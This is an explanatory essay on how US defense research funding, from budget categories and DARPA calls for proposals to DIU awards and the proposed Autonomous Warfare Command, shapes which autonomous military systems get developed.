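# How Defense Research Funding Shapes Which Autonomous Systems Get Built

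## The parts of a defense research funding pipeline

Defense research funding is the money a government spends to find out whether a new military technology can work, build early versions and test them. In the United States, most of it passes through the Department of Defense, which received 41 percent of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022). Part of that money pays for autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step.

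A defense research funding pipeline is the sequence of budgets, calls for proposals, awards, tests, reviews and purchases that takes a technology from idea to military use. Congress and the Defense Department built the American pipeline piece by piece over decades. The program for small firms dates from 1982, and the office that adapts commercial products dates from 2015. Each piece has its own rules and money, so a drone can do well in one and have no funding for the next stage.

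Since September 2025, Executive Order 14347 has allowed the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), updated in September 2026, describes this as a secondary designation. Many official documents now use the newer name.

### One navigation program, two machines

Suppose a team writes software that lets a small drone work out its position from camera images, without a satellite signal or a radio link to a pilot. The software can fly a quadcopter carrying bandages to a wounded soldier, planning the route, steering around power lines and landing beside the medic. The quadcopter is autonomous because nobody directs the individual steps, and it poses very little danger.

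Now the team installs the same software, with its navigation code unchanged, on a drone with an explosive charge. The team adds a program that recognizes armored vehicles and lets the drone dive on whichever one it finds. The drone is now an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

The department's rules for such weapons make much the same distinction. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers their design, development, testing and use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive's definitions depend on the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A missile that homes in on a tank a soldier picked is semi-autonomous, while a weapon that picks its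 own tank is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call it off. The 2023 wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes such operator-supervised systems.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as the bandage drone, or navigation software still in the laboratory. Senior officials must approve the weapons it does cover before formal development and again before fielding, but someone may have funded the navigation software years earlier. Research funders can therefore determine much of what later weapons will be able to do before there is a weapon to review.

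The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes extending the definition to software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because the lethal decision is made there. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends only tighter wording, because different groups already use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. The choice would affect research funding because the CSIS proposal would reclassify some command software projects as weapons projects.

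### Budget categories

The Department of War sorts its research money by type of work, using codes from 6.1 to 6.8. The amounts below come from its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the itemized list that accompanies the yearly budget request.

| Code | Category | What the money pays for | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge, with no particular product in mind | $2.1 billion |
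| 6.2 | Applied research | Studies of whether an idea could meet a general military need | $6.1 billion |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and subsystems, assembled for experiments | $17.4 billion |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | $103.8 billion |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering for production, live-fire and operational tests | $48.3 billion |
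| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, upkeep of laboratories, studies | $13.6 billion |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems already in use or approved for full production | $132.8 billion |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilots | Software that one budget line can develop, buy and run | $2.0 billion |

A separate account for the Golden Dome missile-defense project brings the total to $343.7 billion.

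Categories 6.1 to 6.3, which the department calls its science and technology budget, make up about 7.5 percent of the request. A grant for camera-based navigation would fall under 6.1, because the department's financial regulation lists navigation among the capabilities that basic research may improve. Universities received nearly half of the department's basic research money in fiscal year 2022, and the department supplies 46 percent of federal money for university research in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A team would use 6.3 money to put the navigation method on an aircraft and fly it. The regulation states that such projects should aim to move into acquisition within the department's multi-year spending plan, but that they do not necessarily do so.

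Each line in the list is a program element, and the third and fourth digits of its number show its category. The Army's element for applied research on "launched effects", drones that soldiers release from aircraft or vehicles, is 0602345A. Its element for advanced technology development on the same drones is 0603345A. The Army requested $22.9 million for the first and $33.1 million for the second. Because the budgets are separate, anyone who wants to carry a result from applied research into development has to find money in the second one.

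The balance of funding has shifted towards the late stages. Basic research falls from $2.7 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $2.1 billion in the 2027 request, while prototype funding (6.4) rises from $35.7 billion to $103.8 billion. The $103.8 billion is uncertain because about $60 billion of it is mandatory funding, which Congress would have to grant outside the regular yearly appropriations. Another $58.7 billion of the whole request is for classified programs, so no outside estimate of spending on autonomy can be complete.

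### Who hands out the money

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research through fixed-term programs, each run by one manager. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, a reorganization in January 2026 made DARPA responsible for technology that only the military needs and left commercial technology to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). Both now come under the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is also the under secretary for research and engineering.

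The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own research offices, through which university groups often enter the pipeline. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for instance, is the main manager of a basic research budget line for which the Air Force requested $302.7 million in fiscal year 2026. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, an entry in a federal budget database, describes the line as funding work in universities, industry and government laboratories.

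Under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, every federal agency that spends $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for small firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). In Phase I, the agency pays a firm to show that an idea is feasible. In Phase II, it pays for further development, usually up to a prototype. Phase III covers production or sale but brings no SBIR money, so the firm has to find a military buyer with a budget, a private customer or an investor.

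The department founded DIU in 2015 to reach technology companies, and DIU looks for products that are on the commercial market or nearly ready for it. It publishes a short statement of a military problem, and companies typically answer in no more than five pages or fifteen slides. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counted 450 prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 to 2023, worth about $1.7 billion. DIU acts more as a broker than as a funder, since more than 90 percent of that money came from its partners, chiefly the military organizations that wanted the product.

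Its contracts are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Companies can sign them without setting up the special accounting systems that deter many commercial firms from government work. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the department can order production from the same firm without another competition.

### From a grant to a program of record

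The camera-navigation idea can now make the trip. The project is invented, but the rules and the obstacles are real.

A university group wins a three-year grant from a service research office and publishes a method that works in simulation and in one corridor. Development can stop there, because the group has produced the knowledge the grant was for and nobody has the job of building anything with it. In this case, two of the researchers start a company.

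The company wins a Phase I award and shows that the method can run on a chip small enough to fly. It uses Phase II money to build a drone that maps a mock apartment block while testers jam its satellite signal. An Army unit tries the drone and likes it, but then the Phase II contract runs out. The soldiers have no authority to buy the drone in quantity, and the office that buys drones committed its budget long ago.

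Some months later, DIU publishes a problem statement that fits. This is plausible because one of DIU's first projects sought a small commercial drone that could detect threats autonomously in tight spaces, including indoors. The company sends its slides. DIU aims to make an award within 60 to 90 days, but GAO found that 85 percent of awards took longer than 90 days, averaging about 172 days. Building and testing the prototype takes another 12 to 24 months.

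After its prototype passes, a small drone company needs a program of record, an acquisition program with its own line in the multi-year defense budget, so that the Army can order drones year after year. Someone must have requested that line in advance, and a new proposal can take almost two years to receive funding. Some technologies have a powerful sponsor at this stage, but a small drone company cannot count on one. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense personally designated the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a program of record.

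People in the field call the gap between the end of research money and the start of purchase money the "valley of death". During this gap, the company must pay salaries without income from either source, and another successful demonstration does not help because the company has already shown that its prototype works. DIU officials told GAO that a prototype may work while the program office struggles to secure long-term funding. About half of DIU's projects with a finished prototype reach production, and even those can wait a long time. Two companies successfully completed prototypes of a small undersea vehicle for the Navy in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2023, one had a production contract, and the other's vehicle was still available to the Navy.

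Another project that GAO examined went faster. It adapted software and hardware so that troops could use public data for targeting, and the military partner had planned money for a purchase before DIU took the project on. The company finished its prototype in 2023 and had a production agreement by November 2024. GAO looked closely at only six projects and did not choose them to be representative, so the contrast is only an illustration. It does fit the way the budget works, since a buyer who reserves money early shortens the gap between prototype and production.

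Some projects should stall, because research managers fund ideas when they cannot yet tell which will work, and DIU officials considered a success rate of about half a reasonable amount of risk. But there is little reason to think the better ideas are the ones that survive the valley. The company can keep going by selling its bandage drone to mountain rescue teams. It can sell the exploding drone only to a military, though investors may fund it if they expect a large order. Which drone survives may therefore depend on whether there is enough money to keep it going until a military buys it.

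Officials call a successful crossing a "transition". The term generally meant that a technology had entered an acquisition program until an August 2022 memorandum widened it to include fielding a new capability and passing technology to industry or another agency, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). A navigation method that ends up in a warehouse robot could count as a transition under the new definition but not the old one.

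### Three meanings of "safer"

Funders, contractors and critics of autonomous weapons all ask for safer systems, often without noticing that they want different things.

One thing they may want is reliability, meaning that the system works as its operator intends. Directive 3000.09 is mostly about this. Testers must establish that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it breaks off or requests instructions when it cannot stay within the time and area its commander set. Engineers call the evidence for such behavior assurance. A drone that hits exactly the vehicles its commander described is safe in this sense, even if the commander described the wrong ones.

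"Safer" can also mean that the system harms fewer people. A March 2018 US government white paper argued that automated identification and tracking can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Any such claim needs to specify what the system is safer than, whether a particular weapon or not striking at all, and whose injuries count. When DIU's director, Owen West, spoke to Congress in May 2026 of reducing risk to the force by replacing "warfighters" with cheap munitions and robots, he meant risk to the military's own people (West 2026). DIU also wants to lower the military's "cost per kill" (DefenseScoop 2026), and a weapon that harms fewer bystanders per strike can harm more of them overall if its lower cost leads to more strikes.

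The remaining meaning is controllability, people's continued ability to stop and correct the system. The June 2026 memorandum requires an ability to monitor the outcomes of military AI and take corrective action. The 2023 directive is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service notes that this does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment in deciding when, where and how to use the weapon.

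These qualities can conflict, as the navigation software shows. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they could operate where the enemy has cut communications. Better navigation makes the armed drone more reliable there because it strays less, but it also makes it practical to send the drone where no order to turn back can reach it. A funder can check reliability by comparing what the drone does in realistic trials with what its commander asked for. Checking controllability requires jamming the link and then trying to stop the drone. Harm to people is the hardest to check because it depends on how often, where and against whom a force uses the weapon, which testing can't establish in advance.

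## Setting priorities and budgets for autonomy

The small drone company with a working prototype got stuck because nobody had asked early enough for money to buy its drone. The Defense Department makes these requests through a yearly cycle called planning, programming, budgeting and execution. Autonomy research goes through the same cycle as the department's other spending, and the people involved decide how much money autonomy gets and what the money is for.

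### The two-year wait

In the planning stage, the department's leaders set out threats and priorities in guidance documents. In programming, each service laboratory or research center decides which projects to propose, estimates their cost and writes them into a program objective memorandum, which senior officials review. A navigation project competes with the laboratory's other possible projects at this stage. In budgeting, the services turn the memorandums into a request, the President sends it to Congress, and Congress appropriates the money. The department spends the money in the execution stage.

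Suppose that in January 2027 a Navy laboratory proposes a drone that navigates by camera. Officials told GAO that building the Navy's budget takes 11 months. The President sends the request to Congress early in 2028, and the money becomes available in October 2028, when fiscal year 2029 begins. The laboratory would wait 21 months, which fits GAO's finding that the wait can last almost two years.

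New projects wait longer for money when Congress passes appropriations late. Under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at existing funding levels, a project that had no money last year has no funding level to continue. The military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that this had never happened before. Fiscal year 2027 has also begun under a stopgap, which runs out on December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator on the appropriations committee who expects another one lasting into February or March.

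Drones change much faster than this. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps assemble the Pentagon's budget, told reporters that they now evolve within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A laboratory that requests a particular drone in January 2027 will probably get money for an obsolete one. It can instead request an ability, such as flying indoors without a satellite signal, and choose the hardware when the money arrives. The department can also put a large sum into one account and let a manager decide later how to spend it, which it is now trying to do. Congress then knows less about what it is paying for, whereas the slow cycle gives it the information it needs for oversight, according to GAO.

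### Who controls the research budget

The under secretary for research and engineering formally supervises all of the department's research, but that supervision is weak, and GAO's February 2026 audit largely explains why. Congress removed the under secretary's authority over the allocation of research money in the defense act for fiscal year 2020. The Army, Navy and Air Force write their own research budgets. Officials in the under secretary's office told GAO that they see only the top-line figures and generally have less than two weeks to review them.

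The office also cannot certify the services' budgets, a power that Congress has given to several other Pentagon offices, including the one in charge of test ranges. A service must send its draft budget to the certifying office early. If that office finds the draft inadequate, the service or the secretary of defense must tell Congress what they will do about it. The certifying office cannot veto the budget, but this process makes it harder to ignore. The research officials said that without this power they rely on persuasion. For example, some in Congress were interested in consolidating the services' separate research on navigation without the usual satellite signals, but the office had no authority to make the services do it.

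The department's main tool for steering is a set of roadmaps, one for each technology area it considers critical. GAO examined 14 of them for information on workforce, infrastructure and industry, which the officials in charge must assess every year. Three roadmaps covered workforce in detail, eight covered infrastructure in detail and five covered industry in detail. The standard was low, since a roadmap had to mention only three items from a list that included skill gaps and recruitment. Nobody had issued guidance on what a roadmap should contain or told the services how much to invest in each area, so a service could follow every roadmap without knowing whether it was spending enough.

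The services object to certification. Army officials expect another layer of review and more delay, and Navy officials expect extra work of little value. The Air Force's objection is stronger. Its officials said that the research office already receives more data than its staff can analyze. If so, more time with the budgets would not help much. The research office estimates that it captures only 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology projects. GAO also found that the services invest in the critical areas, though at uneven levels, so the audit is better evidence of weak oversight than of bad choices. The department accepted GAO's recommendations on roadmaps and strategies, but certification would need an act of Congress.

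A priority announced by an under secretary changes spending only if someone gets the project into a service's program objective memorandum or persuades Congress to add the money afterwards. Getting it into the memorandum means persuading laboratory directors and service budget staff before they finish their proposals. Offering the services money works only if the money is additional. Army officials thought the research office's fund for joint experiments was "free money" until they learned that it would come out of their other research funds, and in 2025 the department proposed cancelling the fund. An announced priority has a budget only if someone can name the program element that pays for it.

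### Fourteen priorities become six

The department had already replaced the list that GAO was auditing. In November 2025 the under secretary, Emil Michael, cut the 14 critical technology areas to six. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) names them as applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonic weapons. The new list drops "trusted AI and autonomy", and the nearest successor, applied artificial intelligence, concerns faster decisions and command systems.

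"14 priorities, in truth, means no priorities at all," Michael said in a statement that DefenseScoop reported. He had also said that areas off the list would keep their budgets, and he wanted the list to favor technology the department could deliver soon, leaving long-term work to DARPA and universities. Five months later the department asked for more money for drones than ever before, although the list, read as a guide to spending, would have suggested that autonomy was going out of favor.

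### What autonomy gets

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for autonomy | $13.4 billion | $53.6 billion, including drone platforms and contested logistics |
| Request for defense against drones | $3.1 billion | $21 billion, including munitions and advanced systems such as robotic wingmen for fighter pilots |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million received | up to $54.6 billion requested |

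The two years are not quite comparable, because the 2027 figures include more kinds of equipment. Toh and Ayoub (2026) point out in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that even the older figure, $13.4 billion, covers much besides AI and leaves out AI in other systems.

Most of the increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the department set up in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to field thousands of cheap drones. The group tests companies' drones and the software that coordinates them, and the services will run many of its programs. Its request is about 240 times what it received the year before, apparently the largest one-year rise for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

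These sums are nearly impossible to divide between research and purchasing. The group's $54.6 billion is in the research account and is more than twice the department's whole science and technology budget of $25.6 billion. Yet a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion for unmanned systems covers procurement, operations, training and upkeep. Whitney defended the research label, saying that "you can buy items with research and development" and that the group would keep buying small numbers of changing products. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that all of the roughly $70 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment was going into "existing systems and technologies". A 240-fold rise in one research line therefore does not mean 240 times as much research. Budget categories 6.1 to 6.3 are a better guide to how much research is being funded.

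Congress has not agreed to the 2027 sums. Nor can anyone simply look up how much it enacted against the $13.4 billion requested for 2026, because it votes money by budget line and autonomy is spread across many lines. For 2027, the Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion through reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget legislation outside the yearly appropriations. *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) listed reconciliation among Congress's unfinished business in late October.

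The Senate's draft defense bill would give far less to drones than the Pentagon requested. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion in regular appropriations for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The stated purpose is to move more of the drone effort into the base budget, which suggests that the Pentagon had left most of it to reconciliation.

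The committee objects to one-time money because stopgap laws do not extend programs that depend on it, and because the department had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. In early December 2026, the group's budget for the current year could still be roughly a quarter of a billion dollars, a few billion, or more than fifty billion, so companies had to decide whether to build drone factories without knowing the amount.

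### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a permanent organization to control this money. On September 30, 2026, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Combatant commands normally run operations with people and equipment that the services supply, but this one would have "service-like authorities", including its own budget and purchasing authority. Each service would also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

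The idea grew quickly. By May, Hegseth had announced a smaller command that would sit beneath an existing one, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a command under a four-star general in its version of the annual defense policy bill. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the current schedule, set out in a November 30 memo. Officials are to discuss the buying powers with Congress by December 31, choose by January 7 a commander for the President to consider, and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. Owen West, on leave as DIU's director, runs the project.

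A new combatant command needs authorization in law. West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The resulting command could have a staff and a mission but only delegated purchasing authority.

With full powers, the commander could refuse to pay for a project, which the under secretary for research cannot do. The command's approved mission suggests how a commander would use that power. It includes "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. A commander with that mission has good reason to buy cheap drones in large numbers and less reason to pay for years of work on improvements such as making a drone easier to call back.

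Concentrated buying power also worries some former defense officials, who told The Intercept that the plans were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a blog post summarizing the outlet's reporting.

### Military need and what firms have to sell

These priorities have two common explanations. On the demand account, the military sees a threat and pays for a way to counter it. On the supply account, firms and their investors have products to sell and persuade the military that it needs them.

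The war in Ukraine supports the demand account. Whitney said the United States has to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones, cheaply and in large numbers. Even Toh and Ayoub, who are critical of the industry, accept that the war partly inspired the Pentagon's autonomy projects. Michael also cited the threat in the memo cutting the technology list, according to the University of Arizona.

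The war with Iran is weaker evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee names Iran among the adversaries behind its 2027 figures and says that military operations in 2026 exposed low munitions stocks and slow buying of new technology, but it does not tie the war to any sum for drones. The department had also asked for a large increase for autonomy in June 2025, and set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group that year, before the United States struck Iran in February 2026. The war may have made the 2027 request bigger, but it cannot have started the trend.

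The evidence for the supply account is that contractors' defense revenue and lobbying have grown. Toh and Ayoub calculate that the defense revenue of Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and the software that runs them, grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. The data company Palantir reached $903 million. Between 2020 and 2025, Palantir roughly doubled its yearly lobbying spending to $4.4 million, and Anduril tripled its spending to $1.7 million.

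People from the industry have also moved into the institutions that set priorities. A former senior director at Anduril became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, though he promised to give up his remaining stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab serve as Army Reserve officers who advise on AI strategy, and the Army says they will have no part in its contracts. Bot Mutiny reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, is one of three leaders of a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare.

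None of this shows that a lobbyist or adviser changed a particular budget line. Good products and a real need could also explain the fast growth. If lobbying money decided priorities, the older contractors should be winning, and perhaps they are, at least in Congress. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and took in $76 billion in defense contracts. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans list $4.1 billion for 25 additional F-35 fighters, which Lockheed Martin builds, compared with an additional $3 billion for the drone group.

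The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters usually allow. The war in Ukraine can explain why the Pentagon wants drones in large numbers, but not which drones it chooses. Once officials decide to spend tens of billions of dollars quickly on existing technology, they can choose only from what companies already make, which favors firms that built products before receiving any order. This kind of supplier influence results from the deadline and requires no improper contact.

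A manager who wants to know which force is stronger in a program can check whether soldiers described the need before the product existed, and whether the program drops products that fail in use. Toh and Ayoub report, for example, that the drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming, and that Ukraine made only limited use of them. The Pentagon should be reluctant to buy drones like those if the war in Ukraine is its reason for buying.

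## Writing the call for proposals

Once a priority has funding, someone has to tell researchers which problem to solve. At DARPA that person is a program manager, usually a scientist, engineer or officer who serves for a few years. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* offers recruits a two-year term that may be extended to four, and asks them to apply with a sketch of a new program. One office director estimated that a quarter of the staff leaves each year. DARPA wants this turnover because people who stay long tend to avoid risks.

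### From an idea to a call

Managers start by answering a set of questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. Slightly reworded, the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* are:

1. What is the goal, in plain words without jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
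4. Who would care if it worked, and what would change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded?

The health research agency ARPA-H (2024) uses these questions too, so the military content comes from the answers. For the drone that navigates by camera, a manager who thinks medics would care might set a final exam in which the drone finds a wounded soldier in an unfamiliar building. A manager who thinks a strike unit would care might set one in which it follows a vehicle whose driver is trying to lose it. Both programs would begin with much the same navigation research, but researchers who have to pass the strike exam would soon be working on pursuit.

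Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who managed DARPA programs from 2011 to 2014, explains in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) that the manager also has to say why DARPA should be the one to pay. The manager then has thirty minutes to present the idea to the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leaders, and another thirty to answer their questions. Larry Jackel, who ran robotics programs there, writes in *Program Management at DARPA* (2019) that office directors coached their managers for this presentation, but the agency's director made the final decision.

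With approval, the manager writes a broad agency announcement, a public call that states a research problem and invites proposals. Around the same time, the manager usually holds a "proposers' day" to explain the program. Under the federal procurement rules in *FAR Overhaul*, an agency may use such a call only when it can expect proposals with different technical approaches. A supplementary defense rule, *235.016 Broad agency announcement*, lets the department use these calls for everything from basic research (6.1) to prototypes (6.4). The department cannot use them to buy a specific system or products in quantity, according to *Contracting Cone*, a Defense Acquisition University guide. A manager could therefore ask for ways to fly indoors without a satellite signal, but not for five hundred quadcopters.

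DARPA once funded research without written calls for proposals. In the 1960s a manager might phone a researcher, agree on a project and receive a proposal that was all but approved before it arrived. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made those researchers legal competitors and limited what officials could discuss with them. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, traces the broad agency announcement, a written call for proposals, to a workaround by Stephen Squires, a DARPA official. Arranging projects by phone had been quick, but university departments outside the network complained that DARPA overlooked them. The written call gave them a way to apply. Its wording also mattered more, because managers could no longer settle the details in conversation.

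### How much the manager decides

University professors review proposals at the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, while at DARPA the manager picks a small team of government employees to do it. Jackel typically received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund. His team ranked them, and the director told him how far down the list he could fund. Later managers asked for short papers first and encouraged only promising applicants to write full proposals, so their influence on the field began before the formal review.

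A professor reading grant proposals judges whether the research is good, but a DARPA manager also has to judge whether it helps the program because, as Fisher puts it, the proposals are the means by which the program succeeds or fails. An excellent proposal on a neighboring problem will therefore lose. Once the work starts, the manager visits teams, drops approaches that no longer look worthwhile and adds resources elsewhere. Jackel reported to his superiors about once a year and otherwise ran his programs largely on his own.

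Fisher used this freedom to fund formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. Many computer scientists thought these methods worked only on toy problems, but she persuaded DARPA to spend $80 million on them over four and a half years. In a 2017 test, hired attackers who already had access to part of a helicopter's mission computer could not break out of that part to disrupt the flight. A panel of professors who shared the conventional view might well have rejected the idea. Fisher is describing her own success, though, and not every project of this kind works out. In the 1980s DARPA funded a self-driving scout vehicle that the Army had shown little interest in, expecting the Army to want it after seeing it drive. DARPA eventually dropped the main contractor.

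Managers have not always had this much freedom. Gilliam shows that in DARPA's early computing office the directors often chose the goals and left managers to decide how to reach them. Heilmeier applied his questions strictly enough to block exploratory projects. In the 2000s another director, Tony Tether, often made managers secure a promise of further funding from a military service before they began.

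### Seven thousand defense calls

If managers and other officials steer research through what they write, the calls for proposals should show it. David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman looked for this evidence in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website and kept only the PDF files among the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. That left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

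They used software to search the documents, sort them by topic and find programs that the department reissues regularly, then read selected calls closely. They followed three series over time, all of which the department labels basic research. One funds university teams on topics that change each year, one funds individual professors, and the Minerva initiative funds social science. They also searched for DARPA documents mentioning AI, got 101 results, and analyzed a selection that described battlefield uses.

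In the basic research calls, officials asked for open-ended work and then tied it to military needs. The 2024 call for professors invites "blue sky" research in bold type but requires a link to long-term national security. It also lists training students for the defense workforce among the program's aims. An Army call on laser sensing suggests that the results could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", a way to regard their work as separate from its use in war.

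They also identify a recurring formula they call "one small problem". The writer of a call praises a method's progress, names a limitation and asks for research to remove it. In a 2021 call, for example, the writer credits reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with dramatic success at chess and Go, then doubts that it works on practical problems. The formula justifies past and future funding and directs new work towards military conditions.

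The calls changed sharply in how they treated deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI. In 2017 and 2018, officials wrote of its "crippling fragility" and doubted that it could control military systems. Several calls barred proposals that used it. By 2020 and 2021, officials wrote as if AI's arrival were inevitable, though they still warned that tiny changes to an image could defeat it. One official predicted, without giving evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

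Widder and colleagues see this as rehabilitating AI's image without clear public successes in military use. But the technology was also improving quickly, and the prediction about cyber tasks now looks cautious. The earlier distrust wasn't uniform either, since one 2017 call in their sample invited deep learning for analyzing networks. Their criticism of the reasoning holds up better, because an official who predicts the future without evidence gives researchers no way to judge whether the program rests on a sound idea.

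### Mind's Eye: from verbs to surveillance

One of the DARPA calls they analyzed, from March 2010, shows how a scientific question becomes a military task. DARPA's advance notice, which a trade association reprinted as AIA's *Mind's Eye Industry Day April 20, 2010* (2010), starts with a gap in computer vision. Software was getting better at recognizing objects, the "nouns" of a scene, but could not recognize actions, the "verbs". The notice describes the program as fundamental research.

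DARPA then asked for a smart camera that could report on activity in an area, and told researchers to assume that it would ride on a small ground robot. Keller (2010) summarized the reasoning in *Artificial intelligence and machine vision for unmanned vehicle smart cameras*: human scouts were scarce and worked at great risk, and commanders expected machines to take over long watches. When DARPA announced the winning teams ten months later, its statement, quoted by UPI (2011), described the surveillance mission first and then the science.

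The setting shaped the examples, which included a vehicle approaching a checkpoint and a person leaving a building. The camera was supposed to learn what was ordinary in one place and alert soldiers to anything else. It was also supposed to predict what would happen next, for instance that a boy carrying an object towards a soldier would hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that the soldier might instead use lethal force against the boy.

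DARPA also set the benchmark, a list of 48 verbs such as "approach", "fly" and "walk". It hired twelve research teams and three teams to build the software into robots, with about $5 million for the first year, and brought in the Army Research Laboratory as the "customer". Yet the program's manager, James Donlon, told Communications of the ACM that the military use was "just one exemplar" of the benefits. Bruce Draper of Colorado State University, a researcher on one of the teams, said the National Institutes of Health was interested in using such software to learn which playground equipment gets children moving.

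Donlon had a point, since recognizing actions is useful in many places, but the setting still affected what researchers built. In the same year IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, published a call for its *Automated Low-Level Analysis and Description of Diverse Intelligence Video (ALADDIN) Program* (2010), which concerned clips that ordinary people upload to the internet. Such clips can show any scene, so software that handles them has little chance to learn what is normal on one particular street. DARPA had introduced its program as fundamental research, but it gave Draper's group at Colorado State University a surveillance goal, which the group describes on its *Mind's Eye* project page as an intelligent camera for persistent surveillance.

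### Does military money bend the science?

Mind's Eye is one program, and the wider study has limits that Widder and colleagues partly acknowledge. They examined calls, not awards or results, and they describe their findings as indicative. They do not count how many of the 7,187 documents follow the patterns they describe, and they set aside the civilian solicitations they had collected, which could have served as a comparison. Health officials who want research on a disease presumably also praise recent progress and then name what is missing, so the "one small problem" formula is weak evidence of military influence. The kind of problem the writers name, such as how a method performs against an enemy, is better evidence.

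Their claim that military relevance improves a proposal's chances is better supported. The federal rules list "importance to agency programs" as a reason for selecting a proposal, alongside technical merit and available money.

Researchers also influence the military, which is why Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment". They found that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after becoming prominent in academic work. Researchers also bring ideas with them when they work at funding agencies. Fisher remained a Tufts University employee while she worked at DARPA, and she got the agency to fund a field she believed in.

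There is good historical evidence that defense money can support open-ended science. The military supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to Paul Forman's figures, presented in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020). Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, finds that physics flourished and diversified under defense funding, in particle physics as well as in the electronics that the military plainly needed. In the 1960s DARPA gave leading computing departments grants large enough to leave them money for their own interests.

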